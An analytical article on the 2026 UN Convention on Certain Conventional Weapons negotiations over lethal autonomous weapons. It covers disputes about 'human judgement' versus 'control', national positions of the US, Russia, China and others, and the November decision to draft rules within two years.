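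The chair removed the paragraph on 3 September. He explained that some delegations could not accept the treaty word "shall", and that the softer "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the decision but did not block the text.

States had a similar disagreement over verbs throughout the draft. China, Russia, the United States, Türkiye and Israel wanted "should" in various places where the chair had written "must". Ireland thought this was a matter for later negotiations. Türkiye wanted a softer duty to ensure individual accountability, arguing that when a weapon finds and attacks a target without human intervention, it is unsettled which person is responsible and on what factual basis. The chair replied that this was why the draft included terms such as traceability.

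### Judgement, control and the order of the words

The dispute at the final session was over what "human control" commits a state to do; nobody argued that machines should be free of it. "Judgement" suggests deciding whether an attack is lawful, which a person can do before launch, while "control" suggests that somebody can also influence what the weapon does. A commander who studies the traffic, sets a time limit and launches a drone he cannot recall has exercised judgement, but he has control only if setting the time limit counts as influencing what the drone does.

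The December text called for human control and transparency in a "context-appropriate" form. A gun defending a ship and a drone over a village need different arrangements, and this wording allows for that, but it also lets each state decide what its context requires.

The transcript of the opening day in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that states disagreed even about whether "judgement" or "control" should come first. The African Group, which speaks for the continent's CCW parties, wanted judgement to precede and inform control, so that a person decides about the use of force before any mechanism carries out the decision. The United Kingdom preferred "control and human judgment". In its view, states put measures of control over their systems, but only humans answer to the law. Its delegate explained: "It is not the system that exercises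 judgment, it is the human." The chair also put control first when he presented the adopted report.

The order probably matters less than a sentence that the chair's August suggestions dropped from an earlier draft, which stated that human control does not imply constant direct control. The suggestions did recognise that people may exercise control directly or indirectly, but Türkiye wanted the sentence back because it gave states flexibility. Türkiye also objected that one of the specific measures no longer applied only "while active in an operational context". It argued that weapons may need limited autonomy to complete a mission when the enemy disrupts their communications. Ukraine asked the group to consider realistic conditions of use, and described judgement and control as means of complying with the law and protecting civilians.

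Stop Killer Robots uses the older phrase "meaningful human control" to mean that users must adequately understand how the system functions and sufficiently limit its operation and effects. This standard is more useful than the word "meaningful" alone suggests, because a reviewer can ask for evidence of both. It doesn't require anyone to steer the weapon. A munition restricted to attacking one type of launcher in an empty desert for an hour might meet the standard without a radio link.

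The specific measures in the text may therefore matter more than the general phrase. The December version included a responsible chain of command, a human assessment of the legal obligations, limits on what the weapon may attack and where, and a way to deactivate it or make it destroy itself. It also barred the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. When the chair revised the draft on 3 September, he kept a list of measures and replaced wording such as "substantially" with the more exact "material".

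Some states objected even to these provisions. Canada wanted to delete the December text's call for due regard to ethical considerations, because humanitarian law does not oblige anyone to consider ethics when operating a weapon. Israel asked to cut a phrase about people "in control of" the weapons, partly because it might reopen the broader debate on human control. Israel and Türkiye also wanted the text to refer only to humanitarian law, where the chair had written "international law". The choice could affect people outside armed conflict, because international law includes human rights law, which governs how police may use such weapons.

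### The case for a treaty

Supporters of a treaty mostly want to ban some autonomous weapons and limit the rest. The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people. It has difficulty imagining realistic combat in which these weapons would not create a serious risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces, criminals and terrorists would acquire them. Autonomous weapons could still lawfully attack objects, but only those that are military by nature. The Holy See would go further and ban systems whose use can be expected to kill civilians incidentally.

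The best argument for specific rules on autonomous weapons is that international humanitarian law (IHL) is too general. It requires commanders to avoid excessive harm to civilians, but doesn't specify how long a drone may search a road. Two governments could apply it honestly and set different limits, one of four hours and the other of half an hour. The ICRC and Ireland both pointed to the CCW's protocol on mines, which restates the general rules and adds specific restrictions, including technical requirements. Ireland's delegate described IHL as a minimum that states can add to.

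But not all of the 66 parties that were ready to negotiate endorsed this programme. The joint statement that Brazil read on 31 August, again for 39 parties, supported negotiations on "an instrument" but did not call it legally binding or mention a ban on targeting people. Stop Killer Robots regards the existing elements as a bare minimum, but some governments that support those elements may want little more. A treaty would also have to deal with the fact that a drone's software is nearly impossible to inspect from outside.

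### The case for existing law

The United States holds that the rules on attacks apply whatever technology the attacker uses, and that the main task is therefore to explain how soldiers can follow them with new weapons. A text that restates those rules inaccurately could leave armies with two versions of the law. The American delegation therefore tried to tie each recommendation to a known obligation. For example, it proposed measures against bias that makes a weapon more likely to attack civilians, rather than a general duty to reduce bias.

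It also argued that state practice is at an early stage. Governments that fix detailed rules now might choose the wrong ones, such as requiring heat maps that later prove useless. Guidance is easier to correct than a treaty, and a state that fears being bound may disclose more about what it does if the rules are not binding. A treaty also would not restrain a government that refused to join.

The weakness of this approach is that each government decides for itself whether it complies. Non-binding guidance would not require other countries to adopt senior reviews like the Pentagon's, or the United States to keep its own.

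### Russia and China

Russia rejects new restrictions more firmly. At the September preparatory meeting, it argued that existing law fully covers weapons with artificial intelligence and that nobody had given convincing reasons for additional bans. It expects such weapons to reduce the harm of war considerably. It accepts that human control is important for complying with the law but wants each state to choose the forms and methods of that control.

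The most reasonable version of this position is that a navy defending itself against missiles in seconds and an army planning strikes over days need different procedures, and that diplomats in Geneva are poorly placed to design either. Russia also helped to reach consensus on the September report and welcomed the result. But if every state chooses its own form of control and nobody else may examine the choice, the shared commitment to human control rules out very little.

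China's position lies between a treaty and national discretion. It supports the continuous development of rules for new technologies within the CCW, and wants them to be neither too loose nor too strict. It warned that a narrow description of the weapons would leave loopholes, while a broad one could hold back future technology or cover missiles that people already control. It asked for the text to cover only weapons designed to kill people.

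The major military powers might accept a narrow ban. A treaty that forbids a few terrible weapons and includes China could do more good than an ambitious one that China, Russia and the United States ignore. But a ban based on China's 2022 description of unacceptable weapons would cover almost nothing that an army wants to buy, and China's request to delete "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" suggests that it would leave the technical standards for all other weapons to governments.

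### The vote in New York and the decision in Geneva

The September report recommended that the CCW's review conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called the agreement a first step towards talks on a possible treaty, and reported that campaigners were already accusing leading countries of stalling. At the preparatory meeting, Austria demanded a mandate to negotiate a protocol and warned that another round of discussions would not settle the open issues. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion.

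In October 2026, 163 states, about five in six UN members, voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. The General Assembly can adopt a resolution by majority, so no single government can block it, but the resolution doesn't oblige states to give up any weapon. The vote mainly made it politically harder to block progress in the CCW talks in Geneva, and showed that supporters might look for another forum if those talks failed.

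On 21 November, a day after the review conference was due to end, the parties agreed to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to draw up the text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia had also resisted binding rules.

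Austria and its allies obtained a deadline and a text to work towards, rather than another open-ended discussion. But the parties again left undecided whether the rules will be legally binding, a question they had postponed in 2023. The experts will also have to decide whether to revive the deleted provisions. If they meet for ten days a year, as the previous group did, they will have 20 days in total. The previous group had 30 and was still rewriting its description of an autonomous weapon in the final week.

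Wording matters more in a treaty than in guidance. States can accept "human control" in a guideline without agreeing on what it means. Under a treaty, a government might one day have to show that a particular strike complied with those words, so it has much more reason to insist on exceptions. A non-binding text might therefore have stronger transparency provisions than a binding one, but governments would be free to ignore them.

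### What Washington and Beijing said

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke of agreement on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

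Taken literally, Bessent's wording would permit most of what the two armies may want to build. A reviewer who approves a target in 20 seconds is involved in the decision, and so is a commander who sets a target profile and launches a drone to search for matches, even though the drone then chooses what to strike. The Chinese phrase is stronger, because control requires more than involvement, but it refers to AI in general and doesn't mention weapons.

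The statements could still be useful if officials turn them into something specific. The United States had announced a dialogue on AI with China in September, along with a channel for reporting incidents. The two governments could use the dialogue to agree, for example, to each keep a record of who ordered an attack near the other's forces. After a collision or a mistaken strike at sea, the record would help them establish whether a person had made the decision or a machine had acted alone.
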